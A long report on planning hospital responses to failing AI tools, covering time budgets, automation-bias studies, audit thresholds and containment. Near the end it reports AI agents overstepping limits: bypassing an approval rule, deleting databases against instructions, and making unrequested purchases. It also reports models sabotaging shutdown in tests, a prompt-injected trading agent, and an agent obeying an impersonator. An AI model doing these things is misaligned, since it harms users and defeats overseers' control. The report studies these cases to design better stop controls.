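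A hospital can apply the same idea to individual failures by first considering severity alone. A failure that could kill or permanently injure someone should stay on the list however rare the team thinks it is. An estimate of how many minutes it would take to detect a failure is more useful than a detectability score, because people can add minutes together and compare the total with a deadline.

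### The time condition

People can prevent the harm from a failure only if

**time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time budget**

Response time runs from the start of the failure, so it includes the time staff take to notice the problem. In a silent failure, noticing usually takes the longest. As with the drivers' takeover times, the estimates should allow for a slow member of staff on a difficult shift.

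Nuclear regulators have used this kind of reasoning for decades. *Issue 27*, in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of safety issues, covers which safety actions must be automatic and which an operator may take, and refers to a 1978 plan for deciding this. The American Nuclear Society's standard *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) sets out how to calculate and validate the time operators need.

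*Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for inspectors from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says that safety systems should keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on an operator. Those 30 minutes start when instruments indicate a need for protection. Nothing indicates a silent AI failure, so a hospital that copied the figure would leave out the time staff take to notice the failure.

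Hospitals rarely have measured times to put into the condition, but *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) provides some. It covers 11,252 chest scans at the University of Chicago, taken before and after an AI tool began moving scans with suspected blood clots in the lung up the reading list. For patients who had a clot, the average wait for a first report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes in working hours. At other times it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, which could be chance. An outage of this tool might therefore add about 22 minutes to the average wait in working hours and very little at other times. Even with the AI, however, one patient in 40 waited more than 199 minutes in working hours.

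### A worked example

The times in this example are invented to show the method, and a hospital or law firm would have to measure its own.

An AI tool recommends how fast a pump should deliver a strong painkiller. After an update, it reads weights recorded in pounds as kilograms, so its doses are 2.2 times what they should be. The nurse starts the pump five minutes after the recommendation, and the patient may stop breathing 15 minutes later. The time budget is therefore 20 minutes from the recommendation.

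In the radiology department, an AI tool sorts the list of scans waiting for a radiologist. The tool may stop working, or it may move an urgent scan to the back of the list without alerting anyone. An urgent patient can wait two hours before the delay does harm.

An AI tool at a law firm drafts a court filing that cites a nonexistent case. The filing is due in five days.

| Failure | Time budget | Notice | Decide | Act | Total | Response |
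|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose too high, found at the hourly check | 20 min | 60 min | 3 min | 1 min | 64 min | Automatic safeguard |
| Dose too high, monitor alarm sounds | 20 min | 8 min | 3 min | 1 min | 12 min | Memory items |
| Scan list stops working | 120 min | 10 min | 10 min | 20 min | 40 min | Card |
| Scan list hides an urgent case | 120 min | 180 min | 10 min | 20 min | 210 min | Automatic safeguard |
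| Filing cites an invented case | 5 days | 2 days | ½ day | 1 day | 3½ days | Managed procedure |

Just noticing the first problem takes three times the available time, so training the nurse to react faster would not solve it. The ward needs a pump that cannot run above a fixed rate. This limit must not depend on the patient's recorded weight, or the same error would raise the limit along with the dose. A breathing monitor brings the total down to 12 minutes, which is enough for a nurse who knows from memory to stop the pump and call for help.

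The two scan-list failures come from the same tool and have the same budget, but they need different responses because staff can see only one of them. When the list stops, the radiologists can follow a card and sort the scans themselves. When it hides an urgent case, they may not find out until a ward calls three hours later.

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*, simulated an automatic safeguard for this. They modelled a university hospital's X-ray list using its real reporting times. When radiologists read the X-rays in order of arrival, patients with a collapsed lung waited 80.1 minutes on average and 890 at most. AI sorting cut the average to 35.6 minutes but raised the longest wait to 1,178, because the cases it missed went to the back. With a setting that missed fewer cases, the longest wait rose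 further, to 1,293 minutes. They then added a rule that moved any X-ray to the front once it had waited too long. The longest wait fell to 979 minutes, and the average rose slightly, to 38.5.

The rule protects patients even if nobody notices the AI's mistake. But 979 minutes is more than 16 hours, so a department with a two-hour budget would need a much stricter limit. Tightening the limit moves the list closer to order of arrival, which makes the AI less helpful.

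The law firm has time for a managed procedure, in which a named person assigns the checks and sets a deadline for each. But if a lawyer generates the draft four hours before the filing deadline, a two-day check would finish too late. The firm would need a card for checking every citation that afternoon, or it would have to file without the AI draft.

### Matching the response to the time

The example suggests a rough rule. If staff cannot meet the time condition, the hospital needs an automatic safeguard or should stop using the tool for that task. If they have seconds or a few minutes, they need memory items, because they have no time to find a document. If they have minutes to hours, they can read a card while they act. If they have days, the hospital can use a managed procedure.

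These boundaries are a matter of judgement, and industries set them differently. Airlines expect pilots to perform some actions from memory, while under ONR's guidance a machine should preferably handle roughly the first half hour. Pilots who were surprised in the simulator left out steps, which gives some support to the nuclear approach. A hospital should probably rely on memorised steps only for failures that it cannot guard against automatically, and keep those steps few and short.

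One failure may also need two responses. The pump limit protects the first patient, but other wards are using the same faulty tool. Their patients have not received a dose yet, so staff have more time and can follow a card for switching the tool off everywhere.

### Hidden dependence on vendors and shared models

The inventory also needs a column for what each tool depends on. A hospital might buy an AI scribe, a letter-drafting tool and a message-answering tool from three vendors that all use the same company's language model. If that model goes down, all three tools stop at once. Each tool's fallback may seem adequate on its own, but all three may rely on the same few secretaries.

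The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends asking vendors for a list of the models and outside services in each product. It also suggests contract terms such as 30 days' notice of routine updates, 72 hours' notice of security patches, and a right to delay or refuse an update. In the warfarin case, notice would have given the hospital time to test the new version on old charts before using it for patients.

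The guide warns that a model's owner may retire it without the vendor having any say, which can force an urgent move to a replacement that performs differently. Whatever the contract says, the vendor can't give the hospital more notice than it gets itself. *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026), the announcement of 15 April 2026, reports that many healthcare organisations don't have a complete list of their vendors. The hospital should therefore plan for the sudden loss of any model that several tools share.

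Different models can also share weaknesses. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that agreement among strong models tended to be unreliable on the same clinical questions that individual models got wrong, so it could give users false reassurance. The study used test questions rather than live patients, but a hospital still shouldn't count a second AI as an independent safeguard until it has checked that the second AI catches the first one's errors.

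### How many protocols to write

Analysing failures takes a lot of staff time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the method in a Finnish children's department. Teams of three to six people spent two to four hours on each of eight processes and found 59 failures. Staff had proposed 19 processes, but seven did not go ahead because the participants had no time. At that rate, a hospital with 40 AI tools would spend about 480 working hours and find about 300 failures.

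Nobody could learn 300 protocols. A large collection also slows decisions, because staff have to pick the right protocol and may pick the wrong one. The 737 MAX crews faced such a choice. Research on how performance changes as the number of protocols grows seems to be lacking, so these effects are plausible but unmeasured.

Writing too few protocols is also dangerous, as Knight Capital's improvised repair showed. The omissions left off the antibiotic teams' lists suggest that some failures will be missing from any list.

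A general protocol covers much of this gap, because many AI failures call for the same first actions whatever the cause. Staff can stop using the output, hold back anything that has not gone out, switch to the fallback and tell the person in charge before they know what went wrong. One remedy can also deal with several failures. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues describe a team that planned to replace the glass bottles used for breast milk, which it hoped would improve four of the five failures on its list. *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology* likewise notes that solutions to the highest-ranked failures may also solve lesser ones.

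One general protocol is better than many specific ones when the first actions are the same and staff cannot quickly tell the failures apart. A specific protocol is worth writing when the general one would be too slow or would cause harm. For example, switching off an AI-controlled ventilator is dangerous unless someone is ready to take over the patient's breathing. A failure may also need its own protocol if someone outside the usual team has to act, such as a pharmacist who must recall a drug. If two specific protocols begin with the same actions, the hospital can merge them.

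## Noticing that the system is wrong and setting triggers

In two of the worked examples, staff would notice the failure only after the time budget had run out. Several experiments have measured how often clinicians notice that an AI system is wrong, though not how long they take. Across the experiments, the share of errors they caught ranged from less than half to more than 80%.

### An AI that recommended dangerous doses

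*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient was a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. The physicians chose an hourly dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. Then they saw an AI recommendation and could change their doses or ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation automatically.

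The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Of the 228 trials, 152 had a safe recommendation and 76 had an unsafe one, either an extreme overdose or an extreme underdose. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. There was no time pressure, and the researchers had allowed about seven minutes per patient.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives the first figure as 92% because it also counts a request for senior help as catching the error. That is generous, because some physicians would probably have asked for help anyway. They asked in 57% of trials after an unsafe recommendation, but they had also asked in 40% of trials before seeing any recommendation.

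Experience made little difference to how often physicians stopped unsafe recommendations. Those with at least five years in intensive care stopped 83% and junior physicians stopped 79%, a gap that could be due to chance. The junior physicians asked for a second opinion far more often, in 70% of trials compared with 28%.

The 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data looked at the AI's screen 37% more when its recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. They seem to have compared the recommendation with their existing impression of the patient. That is enough to reject an absurd dose, but it would not catch a plausible output that contradicts the chart, such as a medication list that omits the patient's warfarin.

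Each physician had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse tried three times to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, gave way and accepted a recommendation they had meant to stop.

### When unsafe recommendations are rare

One in three recommendations in the simulation was unsafe, and no hospital would knowingly keep a tool that bad. Suppose instead that 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and physicians stop them at the same rates as at Imperial:

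| Recommendation | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Safe | 284 | 696 | 980 |
| Total | 301 | 699 | 1,000 |

Only about 1 stop in 18 is correct, compared with about 6 in 10 during the simulation. The physicians are as good at the task as before, but they now see 49 safe recommendations for every unsafe one and disagree with many of the safe ones. A hospital that paused the tool after every stop would pause it about 300 times, while one that ignored the stops would ignore 17 real warnings.

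A needless stop may do little harm, because the physician gives the dose they had already chosen. But Festor and colleagues point out that a tool designed to improve on current practice will sometimes be right when it disagrees with physicians, so some needless stops would discard better advice.

Neither rate is likely to be the same on a real ward. The 83% is probably too high for everyday errors, which are seldom so extreme. The physicians also had no other patients waiting and knew that nobody had yet tested the tool in live care, and the researchers asked them outright whether they would stop each recommendation. The 29% may also be too high for other kinds of tool. Nobody knows the best doses for sepsis, and the physicians' own first choices varied widely even though they had the same information. A doctor checking whether a scribe recorded the right allergy can compare the entry with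 a fact, and should reject fewer correct entries.

### Errors that look plausible

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that used subtler errors. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify*, describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

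The physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. They put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If these figures average all six cases, the gap in the three cases with flawed recommendations was about twice the overall gap. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician.

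The same team then tested a warning cue in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, three of which were wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, next to each recommendation, an accuracy score and a coloured traffic light derived from the average of three different language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

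Such a cue can alert users to an otherwise silent failure, but only if the rating models recognise the error. Strong models can agree on a wrong answer, as noted earlier, so the light might sometimes be green when it should be red. Errors that researchers insert on purpose may also be easier for a second model to spot than errors that the models share.

Explanations seem to help less. McKnight's Senior Living reports an earlier study in which clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly on their own. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that their accuracy fell to 61.7% with a systematically biased AI model, and was 63.9% when the model also explained its predictions. The small improvement could be due to chance.

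A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as an AI may have copied it or may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates these two possibilities. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations with the display and 38.8% without it.

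So the doctors often made the same mistake without the AI. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the AI's influence than the 55.8%, though it was not statistically significant. The errors were the assistant's own, which makes them more realistic than planted ones. The assistant was also useful overall. With it, the doctor's three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3%. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

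An older experiment, Dratsch and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), found much worse results (reviewed in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion*, 2026). In it, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

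In these mammograms the AI suggested something false, but Sánchez also describes a 2026 eye-tracking study of AI that missed cancers. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. Readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance. This experiment is the closest of these to the case of the missing warfarin, although the sample was small and contained unusually many AI errors.

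The problem also predates modern AI. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of software that interprets heart tracings. Clinicians accepted its wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

### What time pressure changed

Only one of these experiments, reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), deliberately varied how much time people had. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. Each time, half of the images had a time limit.

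Rosbach and colleagues counted a case of automation bias whenever an expert made a correct estimate without AI and then accepted a wrong AI estimate. This happened in about 7% of estimates. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI.

A standard measure of reliance shows how the errors can grow without becoming more common:

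**weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)**

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its answer. In an invented example, a pathologist correctly estimates 40% and the AI estimates 80%. She gives the AI a weight of 0.3 and answers 52% when she has time to think, but gives it a weight of 0.45 and answers 58% when she is in a hurry. The AI misleads her once in either case, but her error grows from 12 to 18 percentage points. In the experiment, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own, and its influence grew under the time limit.

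Festor and colleagues applied the same measure to the doses at Imperial and found that it did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician can therefore refuse a recommendation and still move their own dose toward it.

On average, the AI improved the pathologists' estimates and offset some of the accuracy they lost when hurried. A busy pathologist may therefore do better with the AI on most images and worse on the few where it is badly wrong. Time pressure could still make people miss errors more often, since a study of 28 experts may be too small to detect a modest increase. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Whether reliance rises or falls may depend on the task and on how long it takes to check the automated answer.

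The other experiments provide little evidence about haste. In the Pakistani trial, both groups had 75 minutes, or 12.5 minutes per case. None of these experiments reproduced the conditions of an emergency radiologist who checks an AI-written report in 45 seconds.

### Why the results differ

The size of the error probably explains much of the disagreement. An extreme dose stands out to any intensive-care physician, but a mammogram rating one category too high may look reasonable. The Pakistani researchers deliberately chose subtle errors.

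Whether people form their own view first may also matter. The physicians at Imperial had to commit to a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation, which gave them something to compare it with. The Spanish doctors saw suggestions while they were still talking to the patient. Sánchez suggests that doctors list possible diagnoses before they consult an AI, though nobody has tested whether this prevents these errors. The pathologists had also made their own estimates first, but two weeks earlier, so they were very unlikely to remember them.

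Researchers also set people's expectations differently. At Imperial, they told physicians that the tool had not been tested in live care, while the mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions in a row. Researchers measured related but different outcomes, namely stopping a recommendation, scoring well on a written case and agreeing with a wrong diagnosis, so a detection rate of 83% on one does not contradict a large drop on another.

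Experience protected people in some studies but not in others. It reduced the damage in the mammography experiment, and more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But at Imperial, seniors and juniors stopped similar shares of unsafe recommendations. Confidence is a poor guide, since the pathologists who felt more certain of their answers while using the AI also relied on it more.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated cases with unusually many errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics, where researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is weak evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial did not test whether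 physicians would catch a wrong assessment.

A hospital therefore cannot assume that its staff will match the detection rates in these studies, but it can expect them to miss some errors, especially plausible ones, and to reject some correct outputs.

### Triggers that one person can act on

A rule that tells staff to report any output that looks wrong leaves them to make the same judgement as the people in these experiments. A useful trigger is a condition they can check, and two people who look at the same case should agree on whether it is present. Four kinds cover most AI failures:

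| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with the patient or the source data | A high-risk drug is on a chart but missing from the draft, and nobody recorded a decision to stop it | Staff must look at the source |
| Cluster of overrides | Clinicians reject 40 of 100 recommendations when the usual number is 30 | People also override correct outputs |
| Vendor notice | The vendor announces an update or reports a fault | The vendor may not know about the fault |
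| Audit result | Reviewers find six or more errors in 100 outputs | It takes time to collect the sample |

A contradiction is a personal trigger, because one person can see it in a single case. A physician who sees that the AI used a weight of 154 kg for a 70 kg patient has found a contradiction, while one who would have chosen a lower dose only disagrees with the AI. Most of the needless stops at Imperial were presumably disagreements. If checking facts cut needless stops from 29% to 1% of safe outputs, staff would stop about 10 safe outputs in 1,000 instead of 284. The 1% is an assumption, but even a rate several times higher would be a large improvement.

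Staff cannot check everything, so the hospital has to decide which facts to check. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* lists the details in a clinical note that most need verification: medicines, doses, allergies, left or right side, follow-up, and negations such as "no chest pain". For a medication list, a ward might require the doctor to compare every blood thinner, insulin and strong painkiller with all current charts before signing. Naming the items matters because the physicians at Imperial did not go back to the chart unprompted when a recommendation was unsafe. The check should be quick enough for a busy shift.

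Patients can also reveal errors. If a patient asks why warfarin is missing from her medication list, her question triggers the protocol just as a mismatch with her chart would. Lawyers can similarly check citations against legal databases, and a case that appears in none of them would trigger the firm's protocol.

Poor patient outcomes are a weaker signal that the system is wrong. Digital Health Insights reports experiments in which doctors failed to notice that a treatment was completely ineffective, even when they had evidence that patients had not healed. The doctors were also no better than laypeople at spotting an AI system's classification errors.

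One contradiction need not always stop the tool everywhere. If the error could kill or permanently injure someone, as a missing blood thinner could, the trigger should start the full protocol at once. For a less serious error, staff could correct the output, report it and check the next few outputs for the same fault. Finding it again would start the full protocol. The trigger's wording should settle beforehand which response applies, because a clinician who has to argue the point may give way, as the two junior physicians did with the nurse. It should also name who may pause the tool.

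### Triggers that need many cases

Some failures are invisible in any single case. Sánchez describes a sepsis-prediction model, made by the health-record company Epic, that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one alert at a time and could not work out either figure. An organisational trigger relies on someone collecting information across patients and wards.

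Software can count overrides automatically, but a simple count is not very sensitive to a rise in unsafe recommendations, because physicians also stop many safe ones. At the Imperial rates, physicians would stop about 30 of every 100 recommendations from a tool that is unsafe 2% of the time. If a faulty update raised the unsafe share to 20%, they would stop about 40. A rule that paused the tool at 40 or more stops in 100 would pause the sound tool about 2% of the time, yet it would catch the faulty one only about half the time.

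A cluster of similar overrides is more informative than the total number. If three pharmacists on different wards add the same drug back to a list on one day, the hospital has good reason to suspect a common cause, even if the overall override rate has not changed. The pattern is visible only if the system records what clinicians changed and why. Sánchez similarly proposes that doctors document their reasons for accepting or rejecting AI advice.

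A low override rate does not prove that a tool is safe. Sánchez notes that it may mean the model is accurate or the cases are simple, but it may also mean that clinicians accept everything or that the software gives them no practical way to disagree. A high rate may come from people dismissing alerts they are tired of. Sánchez therefore advises against using override rates as the only measure of performance, and wants researchers to test these rates before hospitals rely on them.

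A vendor notice can cut the time it takes to detect a fault to almost zero. The update itself should be the trigger, because a vendor may not know about a fault that depends on how one hospital uses its charts. A notice about a fault at another hospital should also be a trigger.

Notices need a named recipient who checks them every day and knows how to respond to each kind. Otherwise they may be as useless as the 97 emails that Knight Capital's staff received before trading opened.

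### Choosing a number for an audit

The pausing rule in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* does not specify an error rate, and its effect is untested. A hospital can still calculate how a threshold would perform before adopting it.

Suppose that reviewers compare 100 randomly chosen outputs with the source records. The hospital accepts a tool that makes errors in 2% of outputs and wants to pause one that makes errors in 8%. If errors occur independently, with probability p for each output, the chance of finding at least six is

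**P(6 or more) = 1 − the sum, for k = 0 to 5, of C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ**

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from 100. Each term in the sum is the chance of finding exactly k errors. The same calculation works for other thresholds:

| Pause if the sample contains | Chance of pausing a tool with 2% errors | Chance of pausing a tool with 8% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more errors | 14% | 96% |
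| 5 or more errors | 5% | 91% |
| 6 or more errors | 1.5% | 82% |
| 8 or more errors | 0.1% | 55% |

Six is a reasonable compromise if pausing the tool is disruptive. A hospital with a good fallback could choose five or four, because it can tolerate more false alarms.

False alarms add up when a hospital repeats the audit. With a threshold of six errors, a sound tool has about a 17% chance of causing at least one needless pause in a year of monthly audits, and about a 56% chance in a year of weekly ones. Reviewers can check for a false alarm by drawing a second sample of 100 during the pause, since a sound tool has only a 1.5% chance of reaching six errors again. A tool with an 8% error rate would pass one audit 18% of the time and two in a row about 3%.

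Small audits are much less reliable. If the hospital audited 20 outputs and paused the tool at two or more errors, it would pause a good tool 6% of the time and catch a bad one only 48% of the time.

In the warfarin example, about one list in ten was wrong, so a sample of 100 would have contained at least six errors about 94% of the time. At 40 discharges a day, checking every list would produce that sample in two and a half days, before the pharmacist noticed the problem on day nine. Checking only 10% of the lists, the share that one of Macrae's interviewees suggested, would take 25 days. Reviewers would also have to check the separate chart, because the faulty lists would seem correct when compared only with the charts the tool had read.

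Reviewers also miss errors, and if they spot only four in five, the chance of catching a tool with an 8% error rate falls from 82% to about 62%. The calculation also assumes a random sample. If a fault mainly affects patients on the heart ward, an audit that draws most of its sample from orthopaedics could easily miss it.

The count gives every error the same weight, so the hospital should also keep the personal trigger for dangerous errors. If a reviewer finds one list that omits warfarin in the first ten, they should start the protocol immediately, without waiting for five more. An audit also cannot protect a patient whose time budget is shorter than the time needed to collect the sample, as with the painkiller pump.

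## The first actions and who may stop the system

When staff see a trigger, they have five things to do, in this order:

1. Protect the patient, or the process at immediate risk.
2. Stop relying on the system's output.
3. Contain the failure.
4. Call the system's named owner.
5. Save a record of what they saw.

This order is meant to put the most urgent action first and let staff start before they know what went wrong. Nobody seems to have tested it against another order.

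In the painkiller example, the nurse who hears the breathing alarm stops the pump and calls for help, because the patient has only minutes. She then ignores the tool's other recommendations and uses the ward's dosing chart, which takes no extra time and keeps her from restarting the pump at another wrong rate. Next she contains the failure, because other patients may be about to receive doses the tool recommended. She does this before calling the owner, because the tool would go on recommending doses while she waited for an answer. She turns to the record last because a few minutes' delay rarely destroys it.

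Staff who wait for a diagnosis may settle on the wrong one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law and engineering provide for stopping dangerous systems, describes a 2014 gas release that killed four workers at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas. The control room received high-pressure alarms, but the operators blamed them on a familiar problem with liquid in the vent pipes.

The record should include the output as it appeared, the data behind it, the time, the software version and what staff did next. If the display refreshes every few seconds, a colleague should photograph it with a ward device while the nurse looks after the patient. Patients and families often notice harm early, but Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, points out that clinical AI is largely invisible to them, so the nurse's record may be the hospital's first evidence.

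### When containment comes first

Staff should contain the failure first when the system causes harm faster than they can repair it. Suppose an AI agent wrongly cancels a drug order every 20 seconds, and a nurse needs three minutes to restore one. While she restores the first order, the agent cancels nine more. If she can stop the agent in 15 seconds, she should do that before restoring any orders.

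These numbers are invented, but *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure at an Australian telecommunications company. The company's software agent kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

When two people are present, one can protect the patient while the other stops the system. A nurse alone with a patient who has stopped breathing should treat the patient, even if the agent keeps running.

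### Five levels of containment

A hospital can contain a failure at several levels:

| Control | What it stops | What continues | How stopping can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | One recommendation, draft or action | The tool's output for everyone else | Staff may discard correct advice |
| Suspend one function | One task, such as dose advice | Other functions, which may share the fault | Staff may take the missing output as reassurance |
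| Restrict the tool to advice | Orders, messages and other actions | Suggestions, and orders already sent | Staff suddenly have to carry out every action themselves |
| Stop it in one unit | All use on one ward or site | Use elsewhere | Information may get lost when patients move between units |
| Stop it everywhere | All new output and actions | Queued orders and the effects of earlier output | Every unit needs its fallback at once |

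Staff should choose the narrowest control that covers every place the fault could have reached. If one nurse typed in the wrong weight, rejecting one output is enough. In the warfarin case, a hospital-wide update caused the fault, so stopping the tool only on the pharmacist's ward would have left every other ward exposed. When staff cannot tell how far a fault extends, they should start with the wider control and narrow it later.

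Restricting a tool to advice is useful when its actions are the main danger. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen with his card. As Wang and colleagues note, an agent that could only report would have given him a list. But this restriction is a poor choice when the advice itself is wrong, because even advice that clinicians reject can sway them, as happened at Imperial.

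Suspending an alert creates a different risk. A doctor who doesn't know the alert is off may take its silence as reassurance, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done. The screen should therefore show plainly that the function is off. London's Metropolitan Railway had a similar rule in 1898, which Perez found in the company's rule book. The railway used small explosive charges on the track to warn drivers, and a driver who heard one go off and then saw no further signal had to assume danger.

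### How a stop can cause harm

In July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. A fire broke out in the lead locomotive, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. But that locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes. The air pressure fell, the few hand brakes could not hold the train, and it rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Perez uses the case to show that people who stop a system must also know what will keep it safe afterwards.

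For a hospital, this means finding out what depends on a tool before anyone has to stop it. Staff can switch off a scan-sorting tool with little preparation, because the main effect is a longer wait, but they cannot do the same with an AI-controlled ventilator.

Some tasks also have to finish before the stop takes effect. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. A hospital could similarly let staff finish a procedure with an AI tool if stopping midway would be more dangerous than continuing and they can check the tool's output independently.

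### What an AI agent leaves behind

When an agent stops, it can leave behind half-finished actions, queued orders and active access rights. For example, it may have cancelled one blood thinner but not yet ordered the replacement, leaving the patient with neither. The ordering system will release a queued 6 a.m. dose whether or not the agent is running. Another copy of the agent, or an intruder, can still use any access rights that remain active.

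Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. The AI took the lead in 242, and a person was involved in each step in the other 453. Three of the 12 kinds of failure they identified concern control. In 81 incidents, people could not easily pause, redirect or limit the AI. In 42, an attempt to stop it or hand over to a person failed, and in 42, the people affected could not undo the harm or have it put right. An incident can count as more than one kind of failure.

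Their main criticism is that users can hand over authority but have few ways to limit it short of switching the whole system off. The controls that did work were often outside the product. A Meta employee who works on AI safety watched an agent called OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox and could not stop it from her phone. She had to run to her computer to shut down the program. By then, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

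These counts include only what journalists and database editors recorded, so they don't measure how common each failure is. People seldom report successful stops, and most of the examples come from consumer and office software rather than medicine. Still, the cases show which controls a hospital might lack.

**Limits on access.** Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights, got past a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A hospital agent should have its own account with only the rights its task requires. If it uses a doctor's login, staff cannot block it without locking out the doctor, and the log may not show which of them placed an order.

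In one incident, an attacker gave a trading agent instructions that nobody noticed in the queue until about $106,200 had left the account. A pause button for an agent in a hospital should therefore also hold the agent's pending orders and show them to staff.

One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to react. Any requirement for human approval of irreversible actions therefore has to be in place before the agent starts. Of the 60 incidents in which people saw the problem but had no real chance to stop it, 54 involved an AI that took the lead. Approval steps can also fail, because people who approve hundreds of correct actions may stop reading them.

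Responders need a way to reverse what an AI agent has done. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not put them back. A hospital agent that gave away an operating slot could cause the same problem, and an undo button would not help once another patient had accepted the slot.

To stop such an agent, staff should first suspend its accounts so that it can't add to the queue while they work through it. They should then hold the pending orders and review the log, and a clinician should decide whether to complete, reverse or cancel each unfinished action. Suspending the accounts can interrupt a task midway, so the clinician should check changes to high-risk drugs first. A better-designed agent would complete linked steps together or not at all.

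Typing "stop" does not reliably halt an agent. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after the user had told it to change nothing. Perez also describes laboratory tests in which some AI models sabotaged their own shutdown to finish a task, and most did so more often when the order to allow shutdown was in their standing instructions. These tests were artificial, and resistance was much less common in more realistic scenarios. An agent can also obey the wrong person. A stranger who had copied the owner's display name got one agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. The stop should therefore work through accounts and permissions that the agent cannot change, and it should require proof of identity from whoever uses it.

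### Who may stop what

Perez describes three models from older technologies for who may stop a system. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator. In a California oil refinery, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit gives the order. On a modern train, a passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform but only alerts the driver between stations, where stopping could leave people stranded.

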